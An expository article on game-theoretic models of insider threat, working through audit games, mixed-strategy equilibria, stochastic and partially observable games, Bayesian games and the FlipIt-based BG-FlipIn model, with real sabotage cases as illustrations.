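# Game-theoretic models of insider threat: Nash equilibrium, quantal response and defender reputation

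## The insider, the administrator and a simple game between them

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, data or premises misuses it. The insider can be an employee, a contractor, a supplier's engineer, or someone who has left the firm but still has a working password. Since at least 2008, researchers have used game theory to model the contest between the insider and the administrator who monitors the system. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on both parties' choices.

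Definitions of insider threat differ mainly over intent. Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018) surveyed the literature in *Insight into Insiders and IT* and found that most definitions implicitly assume malice. Practitioners now tend to use broader definitions. In *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) include anyone who has or had authorised access to critical assets and could use it to harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers both and distinguishes two kinds of unintentional insider. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor.

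The insider in these games is a person with authorised access who may misuse it on purpose. Game theory has little to offer on slips, such as mistyping an address, because people don't make them in response to how often the firm checks outgoing mail. Negligence is a borderline case, since ignoring a rule is a choice and the chance of a check may affect it.

Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, sorted 116 American cases of deliberate misuse into sabotage of computer systems, fraud, and theft of confidential or proprietary information. Sabotage is meant to harm the organisation or someone in it, and fraud to obtain property or services by deception. Twenty-one of the cases fell into more than one category, and a recent case would too. The Justice Department's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty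 to Crimes* (2026) describes how Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer, set up tasks to delete administrator accounts and shut down servers, then demanded about 20 bitcoin to stop. Townsend (2026), in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, reported that he was sentenced to 32 months in prison.

The case of Davis Lu is more useful for thinking about games. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, Lu wrote software for a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began sabotaging the company's systems. By August 2019 he had planted code that exhausted servers until they crashed, and he had deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled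 his account. On 9 September 2019 the company put him on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The kill switch then activated and affected thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Lu was sentenced to four years in prison in August 2025.

### Why authorised access hides an attack

Firewalls and login checks exist to keep strangers out, but an insider already has access, and much of what a dishonest insider does looks like ordinary work.

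Fraud is the clearest example of insider activity that looks like ordinary work. Of the 44 fraud cases that Cappelli and colleagues examined, only two involved people without authorised access at the time. More than three quarters of the fraudsters used their own usernames and passwords, almost all used only legitimate commands, and most acted during working hours. A clerk whose job is to edit credit records leaves the same trace in the system whether correcting an error or falsifying a record for money. Most of the fraudsters were exposed by non-technical means, such as a customer's complaint or the suspicion of a coworker or auditor. System administrators uncovered two of the 44 cases.

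Sabotage left more visible signs. Only 30% of the saboteurs used their own credentials, while 60% compromised an account. Most attacks came to light because something broke, and by then the damage was already under way.

These figures are twenty years old, and monitoring tools have changed a lot since. They also cover only misuse that somebody noticed, as does the much larger collection behind the guide by Gardner and colleagues, which holds over 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found the person liable. The true share of well-hidden misuse is therefore probably higher than the case files suggest. Responses are still slow. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) cites research that put the average time to contain an incident at 81 days.

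### Why the attack rate is not a fixed input

The usual way to manage a risk is to estimate how likely an event is and how much it would cost, then spend accordingly. This works for floods because building a wall does not change how often the river rises.

Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, point out that an insider will typically know what defences are in place and plan around them. Lu's kill switch is an extreme example, since he wrote it in advance in case his account was disabled. More ordinary insiders know which policies their managers enforce loosely and which logs nobody reads. If insiders attack more when monitoring slackens, an administrator who treats last year's attack rate as fixed will choose the wrong amount of monitoring. Game theory works out the attack rate and the monitoring rate together.

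Real insiders may not plan so carefully. Over half of the saboteurs in the 2006 cases struck others as disgruntled, and most acted out of revenge. A game can account for revenge, because the value a player puts on an outcome can include the satisfaction of hurting an employer. Impulse is harder to model. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) argues for modelling insiders who overweight immediate rewards and take bigger risks when they feel they have already lost something. The simplest game leaves out impulse and these biases to show what follows from calculation alone, before adding complications.

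### The audit example

*Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard definition of a game for security problems. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, calculated as benefits minus costs.

The audit example has two players. The insider either attacks or abstains, and the administrator either audits the insider's activity or does not. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and both know all the payoffs. The insider gains 4 from an unaudited attack, loses 6 from an audited one (through dismissal or prosecution, for example), and gets 0 for abstaining. The administrator loses 1 for every audit and 5 for every unaudited attack. An audit always stops the attack. The numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary.

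| | Insider attacks | Insider abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Administrator audits** | administrator −1, insider −6 | administrator −1, insider 0 |
| **Administrator does not audit** | administrator −5, insider 4 | administrator 0, insider 0 |

An administrator who relies on past records, which show an attack on one occasion in ten, expects to lose 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average by skipping an audit. An audit costs 1, so the administrator stops auditing. An insider who notices can then attack every time, gaining 4 per attack while the administrator loses 5. If the administrator switches to auditing every time, the insider abstains, every audit wastes money, and the administrator is tempted to stop again.

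A player's *best response* is the action that gives that player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one a player could have done better by choosing a different action.

The way out is a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let the administrator audit with probability *p*. An insider who attacks then expects

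4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*,

against 0 for abstaining. If *p* is below 0.4 the insider does best to attack every time, and the administrator would answer by auditing every time. If *p* is above 0.4 the insider never attacks, and the administrator would answer by never auditing. Neither situation holds still. Only at *p* = 0.4 do attacking and abstaining give the insider the same expected payoff, which leaves the insider willing to mix.

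The administrator's payoffs determine the attack probability, *q*, in the same way. The administrator loses 1 by auditing, whatever the insider does, and loses 5*q* on average by not auditing. These losses are equal when *q* = 0.2.

In the Nash equilibrium, the administrator audits with probability 0.4 and the insider attacks with probability 0.2. The insider's expected payoff is 0. The administrator's is −1, with an expected loss of 0.4 from audits and 0.6 from undetected attacks (0.6 × 0.2 × 5). The administrator would get the same payoff by always auditing. The attack probability of 0.2 can describe either a single insider who randomizes or a workforce in which one in five of the people tempted to attack does so.

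Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs, because it must keep the other player indifferent. Doubling the insider's penalty from 6 to 12 therefore leaves the attack probability at 0.2 but lowers the audit probability from 0.4 to 0.25, since fewer audits are now enough to make an attack unattractive. Reducing attacks in this equilibrium requires changing the administrator's incentives. If the cost of an audit falls from 1 to 0.5, the attack probability halves to 0.1.

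Harsher punishment may well reduce attacks in actual workplaces, as most people expect. The result depends on strong assumptions, above all that both players work out their best responses without error and that the administrator audits less when the penalty rises. An administrator who kept auditing with probability 0.4 after the penalty doubled would deter the insider completely.

Many security models use a stricter kind of game, a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Manshaei and colleagues found this form common in games between one attacker and one defender. The audit example is not zero-sum, because both players lose when an audit catches an attack. Treating it as zero-sum would change the answer. If the insider's payoffs were the negative of the administrator's, an insider facing an audit would gain the 1 that the administrator loses by auditing, whether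 attacking or not, and an insider facing no audit would gain 5 by attacking. Attacking would never be worse than abstaining, because the payoffs would no longer include the insider's punishment. Audits would therefore not deter attacks, and the administrator would have to audit every time.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The assumption that an audit never fails is a simplification. Most monitoring relies on alarms from software or people, and these can miss attacks or flag innocent activity. The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent activity that does.

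If each audit in the example counts as an alarm, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 40%, because the administrator chooses when to audit without knowing whether the insider is attacking. Over 100 rounds at equilibrium, the insider attacks in 20. The administrator audits 8 of those and 32 of the 80 innocent rounds, so four audits in five find nothing. A detector is useful to the extent that it raises the detection rate above the false-alarm rate.

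*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* describes a system in which a committee of automated detectors and human reviewers recommends when to intervene. Committee members receive a reward for intervening against a malicious user and penalties for missing one or raising a false alarm. On a standard set of synthetic activity logs, the system caught up to 28.3% of malicious users before they had taken data out, with false alarms below 1.6%. Catching users this early is harder than catching them at all, and two rival methods caught almost none under comparable constraints.

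Even so, honest users far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand is malicious and that both rates apply per user. Among 100,000 users, the system would catch about 28 of the 100 malicious ones in time. At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, it would also flag roughly 1,600 innocent people. An administrator can usually reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm sounds, but the system would then miss more attacks.

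### Four early models

The audit example assumes that the two players meet only once, know each other's payoffs and never make a mistake. Four early works on insider threat each dropped at least one of these assumptions.

Liu, Wang and Camp (2008), in *Game-theoretic modeling and analysis of insider threats*, replaced the single encounter with a stochastic game, which moves between states with probabilities that depend on both players' actions. The administrator cannot be sure of the current state because the insider's actions are hidden. In 2010, Zhang and others studied how the defender's reputation, meaning what insiders believe about the defender based on its past behaviour, affects the balance between detection and false alarms.

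In the other two studies, players do not calculate perfectly. Kantzavelou and Katsikas, also in 2010, studied an insider facing an intrusion detection system. They replaced Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Tang and others (2011) also assumed that players have limited rationality, and added an algorithm that combines several kinds of information about a user.

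Joshi and colleagues think the game models of this period still start at the wrong point. A reasonably mature organisation has defences running before the insider acts, so they think the game should begin with the choice of those defences, followed by the attack and then the response.

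## Stochastic games: when today's move changes tomorrow's situation

In the audit example, the insider and the administrator meet once, but an employee and an employer deal with each other every working day, and what happens on one day changes what is possible on the next. An insider who copies a password file on Monday can open other people's accounts on Tuesday, or may be fired by then if an audit catches the attack.

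In a stochastic game, the position, or *state*, can change from round to round. Repeating the two-by-two game would not capture such changes, because every round would start from the same position. Shapley (1953) introduced the idea of a stochastic game in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

### States, transitions and Shapley's equation

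A two-player stochastic game consists of:

- a finite set of states;
- a set of actions for each player, which can differ from state to state;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), the chance that the next state is *s′* if the current state is *s*, the insider chooses *a* and the administrator chooses *b*;
- a reward for each player in each round, which depends on *s*, *a* and *b*;
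- a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1, which makes a reward worth *δ* times as much for each round the player has to wait for it.

In the standard version, both players know the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then collect their rewards, and the game moves to the next state. Each player tries to maximize their expected sum of discounted rewards.

The discount factor *δ* can represent impatience. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that it can also represent the probability that the game continues, so *δ* = 0.8 means a 20% chance of stopping after each round. This interpretation suits employment, since people leave jobs for many reasons unrelated to audits. It is also close to Shapley's original model, in which the game had some chance of ending at every step, whatever the players did (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia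 of Mathematics).

A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state, not on everything that happened before it. For example, an administrator might audit 30% of the time in normal conditions and always audit after an alarm. Shapley proved that in a zero-sum game with discounting, both players have optimal stationary strategies, so neither does worse by ignoring how the game reached its current state.

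He also showed how to find them. In a zero-sum game it is enough to keep track of one reward, *r*, which the insider gains and the administrator loses. Suppose someone already knew *V*(*s′*), the amount the insider can expect from each possible next state onwards. The current round would then be an ordinary one-shot game. Each cell of its table would hold today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the players are likely to end up:

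*V*(*s*) = val [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + *δ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) *V*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. "Val" means the value of the one-shot game in the brackets, which is both the highest payoff the insider can guarantee and the lowest payoff the administrator can hold the insider to. The unknown values appear on both sides, but exactly one set of values satisfies the equation. A computer can find it by starting with zero for every state, computing the right-hand side, substituting the results back in and repeating. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by *δ* or less.

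### When an audit can end the job

A small change to the audit example shows how the equation works. The insider's payoffs from attacking stay the same, but an audited attack now also leads to dismissal, which ends the game. Otherwise the insider stays employed and faces the same choice again, with a discount factor of 0.8.

Shapley's equation applies only to zero-sum games, so some of the other payoffs have to change. If the administrator audits an insider who is waiting, the administrator loses 1 and the insider gains 1, as a disgruntled employee might from seeing the employer waste effort. The administrator gains 6 from catching an attack. The table gives the insider's payoffs.

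| | Administrator audits | Administrator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider attacks** | −6, game ends | 4, play continues |
| **Insider waits** | 1, play continues | 0, play continues |

If the players met only once, the game could be solved with the method from the audit example. The insider would attack with probability 1/11 (about 0.091), making the administrator indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The administrator would audit with probability 4/11 (about 0.364), making the insider indifferent between attacking and waiting.

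In the longer game, let *V* be the value to the insider of still having the job. Three of the four cells gain an extra 0.8*V*, because play continues. The audited attack gains nothing. Working through the same two indifference conditions gives

audit probability *p* = 4 / (11 + 0.8*V*),

attack probability *q* = 1 / (11 + 0.8*V*).

An insider who waits gains 1 if audited, so the insider expects *p* from this round and 0.8*V* from the rest of the game. In equilibrium waiting is as good as attacking, so *V* = *p* + 0.8*V*. Substituting for *p* gives 0.16*V*² + 2.2*V* = 4, and the positive solution is *V* ≈ 1.63. The insider attacks with probability 0.081 and the administrator audits with probability 0.325, both lower than in the one-shot game.

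The audit probability is lower because a dismissed insider loses future gains. Keeping the job is worth 0.8 × 1.63, or about 1.30, and an attacker who is audited loses that in addition to the 6.

Attacks fall for a different reason. Catching the insider now saves the administrator an average of 1.30 in future losses. This makes auditing more attractive, so the administrator would audit every time unless attacks became rarer.

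This second effect depends on the vacancy staying empty or going to someone honest. If the firm instead hires a replacement with the same temptations, the dismissed insider loses as much as before, so an audit probability of 0.325 is still enough. But the administrator gains nothing from the dismissal beyond the 6, so the attack probability goes back up to 0.091. Dismissal then reduces audits but not attacks, much as doubling the penalty did in the original audit example.

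The probabilities also depend on patience. With a discount factor of 0.95, the job is worth far more, and they drop to 0.063 for attacks and 0.253 for audits. An insider who has already decided to resign has very little to lose from dismissal, so the one-shot numbers apply again.

### Lye and Wing's network

Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, applied the same method to a computer network. Their attacker is an outsider on the internet, but much of the game takes place after the attacker has taken over an account, which is where an insider would start.

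The network has a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation, behind a router and a firewall. A state records which programs each machine is running (including any malicious ones), whether someone has compromised an account on it, whether its data are intact, and how heavy the traffic is on each of four links. This gives about 4 billion possible states. Lye and Wing selected by hand the 18 relevant to three attacks: defacing the website, flooding the internal network with traffic, and stealing data. In the data theft, the attacker breaks into the web server and installs a *sniffer*, a program that records passwords as they pass over the network. The attacker then uses those passwords to take control of one of the private machines.

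Rewards are mostly measured in minutes of the administrator's time. For instance, removing a compromised account and restarting the web service takes 10 minutes, according to a university network manager. Capturing the confidential data earns the attacker 999, a number chosen just to be large. Lye and Wing set the transition probabilities by intuition. Some events harm the administrator more or less than they benefit the attacker, so the game is *general-sum*, meaning that the two players' rewards need not add up to zero.

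Shapley's equation does not cover general-sum games, because they have no single number that one player maximises and the other minimises. Lye and Wing instead used a nonlinear program whose unknowns are both players' strategies and the value of every state to each player. The constraints require that neither player can do better in any state by switching to another action. The program minimises the gap between the values assigned to the states and the values the strategies would produce. When the gap is zero, the strategies are a Nash equilibrium. The calculation took about 45 minutes on a 600 MHz Pentium III.

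The equilibrium they found puts a price on each stage of an intrusion:

| State of the network | Value to attacker | Value to administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210.2 | −206.8 |
| Sniffer on the web server, undetected | 716.3 | −715.1 |
| Sniffer on the web server, detector installed | 148.2 | −185.4 |
| File server or workstation under attacker's control | 1,065.5 | −1,049.2 |

The two middle rows are probably the most useful to an administrator. A sniffer that nobody has noticed is worth nearly five times as much to the attacker as one that a detector can find. So when traffic first looks suspicious, the administrator's equilibrium strategy is to install a detector every time, which takes 10 minutes. The bottom row is less informative because it mostly reflects the value of 999 that Lye and Wing put in. It still suggests that insiders are dangerous because an employee who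 already runs the file server starts in the state that is hardest for an outsider to reach.

In equilibrium, once the attacker has broken into the web server, the administrator removes the compromised account and restarts the service with probability 0.67, and installs a sniffer detector with probability 0.19. Lye and Wing conclude that it is better to throw the attacker out at once than to keep playing. In their reading, the attacker does better to deface the website and leave (probability 0.33) than to install a sniffer (0.10), because the administrator might notice the sniffer before the attacker benefits from it.

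The rescaled figures, though, leave out the attacker's remaining option, doing nothing, which has a probability of 0.57. This omission matters for insider threats, where an attacker may well stay quiet. An administrator who relies only on the rescaled figures would expect an attacker in this position to act at once, but in equilibrium that attacker is more likely to do nothing.

There could also be other equilibria. Lye and Wing regard this as an advantage of general-sum games, since the administrator would learn about another strong attack strategy from each one. But it is at least as much of a problem, because if the administrator follows one equilibrium while the attacker follows another, neither strategy need be a good response to the other. A zero-sum game avoids this problem. Each player may have several optimal strategies, but they all guarantee the same value, and any of the administrator's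 is a good response to any of the attacker's.

General-sum games are also harder to solve. With eighteen states and three actions in each, each player has 3¹⁸ possible plans, or about 387 million, even without randomising. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that finding even an approximate equilibrium in stationary strategies is PPAD-complete, which makes a fast general method unlikely. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot two-player game is also PPAD-complete, so adding states and future play does not move the problem into a harder class.

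### An insider whose actions are hidden

Standard stochastic games assume that both players know the current state. Lye and Wing knew that this was unrealistic, because an administrator often can't tell that someone has compromised an account. They worked around this by giving the administrator nothing to do in states where the compromise is hidden. Their model therefore omits a large part of an administrator's job, which is acting on suspicions about hidden compromises.

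Liu and colleagues built the administrator's uncertainty about the state into their model, which they call an "insider game". They applied it to a real incident and computed equilibrium strategies to predict the insider's moves and identify the administrator's best response. Homoliak and colleagues describe the insider in this game as committing fraud, which fits the emphasis on hidden action because fraud closely resembles ordinary work.

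Hidden states make a game much harder to solve. The administrator has to replace the state with a *belief*, a probability for each state the system might be in, and revise it as evidence comes in. Revising it is hard because the meaning of the evidence depends on what the insider is doing.

Suppose an administrator thinks there is a 10% chance that an insider has planted a back door, a concealed way into the system. Using the back door sets off an alarm 60% of the time, and ordinary activity sets one off 10% of the time. If an insider with a back door would use it every day, an alarm raises the chance that one exists to 40%. If the insider would use it only every other day, the same alarm raises the chance to 28%. So the administrator needs to know the insider's strategy to form a belief, but the insider's strategy depends on how the administrator will react, which depends on that belief.

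In *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Li, Langbort and Shamma identify this circularity as the central obstacle. Memory is another obstacle, because a strategy that depends on the full history of play needs a separate instruction for each possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### One-sided partial observability

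If the insider is also uncertain about what the administrator has seen, the problem becomes much harder, because each player has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. Much of the recent progress comes from assuming that only the administrator is uncertain. In these games with *one-sided partial observability*, the insider knows the state, the administrator's actions and every alert the administrator receives.

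Letting the attacker see the same alerts as the administrator simplifies the mathematics, because the attacker can then work out what the administrator believes. Both players can treat that belief as the state of the game, and a version of Shapley's equation applies again. The new difficulty is that beliefs vary continuously, so the game has infinitely many states.

*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) presented the first algorithm for one family of such games with no fixed end, in which a team of pursuers hunts an evader who always knows the pursuers' positions. The value of a position depends on where the pursuers are and where they believe the evader to be, but not on the moves that led there. As a function of the pursuers' belief, this value is made up of straight-line pieces, which a computer can store. The algorithm did not scale well.

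*Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) later applied the same information structure to intrusions. The defender sees only the alerts from an intrusion detection and prevention system and must decide how to respond. Both games are zero-sum, so the defender prepares for the worst possible attacker. The 2022 work explicitly includes attackers with inside information about the defender's monitoring.

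The assumption that the attacker sees everything is closer to the truth for insiders than for outsiders, but it is still too strong. A systems engineer might be able to read the security team's alerts, but most clerks cannot. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) notes that a defender who wins against an all-seeing attacker also wins against one who sees less, so the error is on the safe side. However, the defender may spend more than necessary on protection against an insider who knows less than assumed.

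Li and colleagues found a way for the less informed player, here the administrator, to choose a strategy without using beliefs. The administrator keeps a running record, called the "regret", of how much could still be lost in each state the system might be in. The administrator can update this record from the insider's observed actions without guessing the insider's strategy. A computer can then find the administrator's best strategy by linear programming, a standard and fast technique. Li and colleagues tried the method on an intrusion detection problem.

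Their method has two restrictions that matter for insider threats. It requires that both players see each other's actions, even though only one knows the state, so it doesn't cover an insider whose actions leave no visible trace. It also requires that only the informed player's actions can change the state, which excludes the dismissal example, where the administrator's decision to audit helps determine whether the insider still has a job.

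### Objections from Joshi and others

Joshi and colleagues criticise the game by Liu and colleagues for assuming that each player has complete knowledge of the other's beliefs and preferences. They also object that the game is zero-sum, and that having the players move simultaneously leaves out the defences a firm sets up beforehand.

The complaint about mutual knowledge seems the most serious. The administrator in the model may not know what the insider has done, but does know what the insider wants and how strongly. In practice, a firm cannot easily tell a thief, who would stop if the risk became too great, from a saboteur, who would accept dismissal to get revenge. Joshi and colleagues propose adversarial risk analysis, which solves the problem from the defender's side alone and uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about the insider's aims.

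A zero-sum model can partly make up for not knowing the insider's motives. If the payoffs are the administrator's own losses, the optimal strategy limits those losses whatever the insider wants. But that strategy can be burdensome. In the original audit example, treating the administrator's losses as the insider's gains led to an audit every time. If the modeller instead uses a guess at the insider's gains, as in the dismissal example, how well the strategy works depends on how accurate the guess is.

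Zero-sum payoffs also misdescribe many cases, such as fraud. The fraudster wants money, gains nothing from the firm's investigation costs, and would often prefer that both sides avoid a prosecution. Zero-sum payoffs fit sabotage fairly well, since the saboteur wants the employer to suffer.

The objection to simultaneous moves is weaker than it looks, at least while the game is zero-sum. The assumption requires only that the insider not know that a particular audit is coming, and a random audit can remain a surprise even if the administrator planned it months before. The insider may well know the rate of auditing, but in a zero-sum game that knowledge does not help. In the dismissal example, an administrator who announced the optimal audit probability of 0.325 would lose nothing, because attacking and waiting are equally good for the insider at that rate. In a general-sum game, announcing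 a strategy in advance can change the outcome considerably, so the order of moves becomes important.

Joshi and colleagues also criticise treating all attackers as a single player. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that there may be several attackers and defenders, but merged them because the larger game is hard to solve. This is reasonable if the attackers work as a team. Joshi and colleagues accept that independent attackers can each have their own model, but that approach works poorly for a workforce in which some people are malicious, others are careless, and the careless ones are also part of the defence.

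Joshi and colleagues also distinguish detecting an attack from identifying the attacker, which bears directly on the dismissal example. A firm may discover that somebody has passed its plans to a competitor but never find out who. That person still has a job and can do it again, a possibility that they say none of the earlier game models took into account.

Suppose that an audit always stops an attack but identifies the insider only half the time. An unidentified insider gains nothing that round and keeps the job. In equilibrium, the attack probability rises from 0.081 to 0.112 and the audit probability from 0.325 to 0.449. The job's value to the insider rises from 1.63 to 2.25. In this example, at least, shared passwords and poor logs would harm even a firm that stopped every attack it audited, because they make insiders harder to identify.

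### An administrator who learns

An administrator who does not know the insider's payoffs could try to learn from experience instead. Chung (2015) used simulations to compare the two approaches in a University of Illinois master's thesis, *Game Theory with Learning for Cyber Security Monitoring*.

Chung based the attack model on incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The attackers typically logged in with stolen credentials or through a weakness they had already exploited, so they looked like legitimate users. In one case, the intruder logged in at 9:52 a.m., downloaded malicious software at 11:19 and tried to take full control of the machine a minute later. The best time to respond would have been at the download, but ordinary users often download files too.

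The simulated attacker gains access, downloads a file that may be known malware, unfamiliar malware or something harmless, then runs it. The administrator has less information and can recognise only malware with a known signature. At each step of this zero-sum game, the administrator either responds or does nothing. A correct response sends the attacker back to the start, which is milder than dismissal because the attacker can try again.

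Chung tested three kinds of administrator. One solved the stochastic game in advance, with full information about the opponent. The other two used *Q-learning*, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each state. The "minimax" learner took the opponent's actions into account and assumed a worst-case opponent. The "naive" learner ignored the opponent and looked only at its own results. Each administrator faced attackers who used these same three methods and one who acted at random. Chung judged the administrators by how little the attacker gained over many rounds.

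The stochastic-game administrator did best on average, and the attacker's choice of method made little difference to the outcome. But the naive learner did better against a random attacker, and it outperformed the minimax learner overall despite having less information.

The dismissal example shows why an equilibrium strategy can do worse than a crude learner. An administrator who audits with probability 0.325 holds the insider to exactly 1.63, whatever the insider does. Even an insider who plays poorly, tossing a coin each round to decide whether to attack, earns 1.63 against this administrator. An administrator who noticed the pattern and audited every round would gain 4.17 instead of losing 1.63. The equilibrium strategy protects against the best opponent but does not exploit a weak one, which is a reason to model the insider's mistakes directly, as quantal response equilibrium does.

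Chung's results come from one simulated game, and they overstate how well the stochastic-game administrator would do in practice, because it had information about the attacker that no real administrator would have. The naive learner is not guaranteed to settle on a fixed strategy. It also has to suffer attacks to learn from them, and a firm may see only a handful of confirmed insider cases in a decade. Chung also found that the computed policies treated a missed attack as worse than a response to innocent activity, and noted that different rewards could change this. The choice of rewards matters at a centre like the one in the data, where monitoring produced about 140 alerts a day and the vast majority were false.

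## Bayesian games: when the administrator does not know who is malicious

In the audit example, the administrator knows exactly what the insider would gain from an attack. A real administrator deals with hundreds or thousands of people and cannot tell which few would ever attack. A *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, includes this uncertainty in the model.

A player's *type* is the private information that affects how the player behaves, such as being honest or malicious. The *prior* gives the probability of each type before there is any evidence. The standard theory assumes a common prior, meaning that all players hold the same prior and know that the others do too. A strategy is now a plan that covers every type, for example "attack with probability 0.4 if malicious, never if honest". In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, no type of any player can do better by changing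 its part of the plan, given the prior and the other players' plans.

When evidence arrives, the administrator updates the prior with Bayes' rule:

P(malicious | evidence) = P(evidence | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(evidence)

### How many malicious users make auditing worthwhile

Suppose that honest users never attack and that malicious users have the insider's payoffs from the audit example. Let *π* be the share of users who are malicious and *q* the probability that a malicious user attacks. The administrator still loses 1 by auditing and now loses 5*πq* on average by not auditing, so the administrator is indifferent when *πq* = 0.2.

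If half of the users are malicious, *q* must be 0.4. The administrator still audits with probability 0.4, because the audit probability depends only on the malicious users' payoffs, which have not changed.

If a tenth of users are malicious, *q* would have to be 2, which is impossible. Even if every malicious user attacks, the expected loss from skipping an audit is only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is too small to justify auditing. The administrator therefore never audits, and every malicious user attacks.

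The switch comes at one fifth, the cost of an audit divided by the loss from an unaudited attack. At exactly one fifth, every malicious user attacks, and any audit probability up to 0.4 gives an equilibrium.

| Malicious share | Attack probability of a malicious user | Audit probability | Attacks per 100 rounds | Unaudited attacks per 100 rounds | Administrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
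| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | −1 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | −1 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | −0.75 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.5 |

Above the threshold, better hiring does not reduce attacks. A firm that cuts its malicious share from 50% to 25% still suffers 20 attacks per 100 rounds, because the remaining malicious users attack twice as often. Just below the threshold, 15 attacks succeed, compared with 12 above it, but the administrator is still better off because it no longer pays for audits.

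Few firms can have anywhere near one malicious user in five. If one user in a thousand is malicious, random audits are worthwhile only when an unaudited attack costs at least 1,000 times as much as an audit. With so few malicious users, an administrator needs a way to choose whom to audit.

Suppose again that a tenth of users are malicious, and that the administrator can see a warning sign, such as a recent dispute with a manager. The sign is present for 60% of malicious users and 10% of honest ones, and users do not know that the administrator looks at it. Bayes' rule gives

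P(malicious | sign) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.4,

which is above one fifth. Without the sign, the probability falls to about 0.05.

If users then learn how the system works, but not whether they show the sign, in the new equilibrium the administrator audits two thirds of the users who show it and nobody else. A malicious user faces an audit with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and attacks half the time. Attacks fall from 10 to 5 per 100 rounds, and the administrator's average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The detection rate is 40%, the same as with random audits in the original example, but the false-alarm rate is only 6.7%.

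### Malicious, inadvertent and corrupt insiders

In *BG-FlipIn*, Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025) distinguish three types of insider and add an outside attacker. They start from FlipIt, a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource such as a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move subtracts from the player's payoff, and neither can see who has control without moving.

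The defender makes *α* moves per unit of time at a cost of *D* each, and the attacker makes *β* moves at a cost of *A* each. If the defender moves faster, it holds the resource for a share *x* = 1 − *β*/2*α* of the time. If it moves more slowly, *x* = *α*/2*β*. The insider drains a share *γ* of whatever the defender holds, up to a limit *g*, but never takes control. The defender's payoff is *x*(1 − *γ*) − *Dα*. The attacker's payoff is 1 − *x* − *Aβ*, minus any bribe to the insider.

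The insider's payoff depends on type:

- A malicious insider steals for personal gain and gets (*x* − *c*)*γ*, where *c* is the cost of the effort.
- A corrupt insider works for the attacker and gets (*b* − *c*)*γ*, where the bribe *b* is larger than *c*.
- An inadvertent insider leaks data without knowing that there is a game, and gets 0.

A closed-form formula gives each player's equilibrium strategy. The insider drains either nothing or the maximum, because the payoff is proportional to *γ*.

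| | Defender's rate *α* | Attacker's rate *β* | Insider's share *γ* | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender faster, insider abstains | 1/(2*A*) | *D*/(2*A*²) | 0 | 1 − *D*/*A* |
| Defender faster, insider steals | 1/(2*A*) | *D*/(2(1 − *g*)*A*²) | *g* | 1 − *g* − *D*/*A* |
| Defender slower, insider abstains | *A*/(2*D*²) | 1/(2*D*) | 0 | 0 |
| Defender slower, insider steals | *A*(1 − *g*)²/(2*D*²) | (1 − *g*)/(2*D*) | *g* | 0 |

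The defender gains only by moving faster than the attacker, which happens when its move cost is low relative to the attacker's. Yet Jiao and colleagues found that a higher move cost can help the defender.

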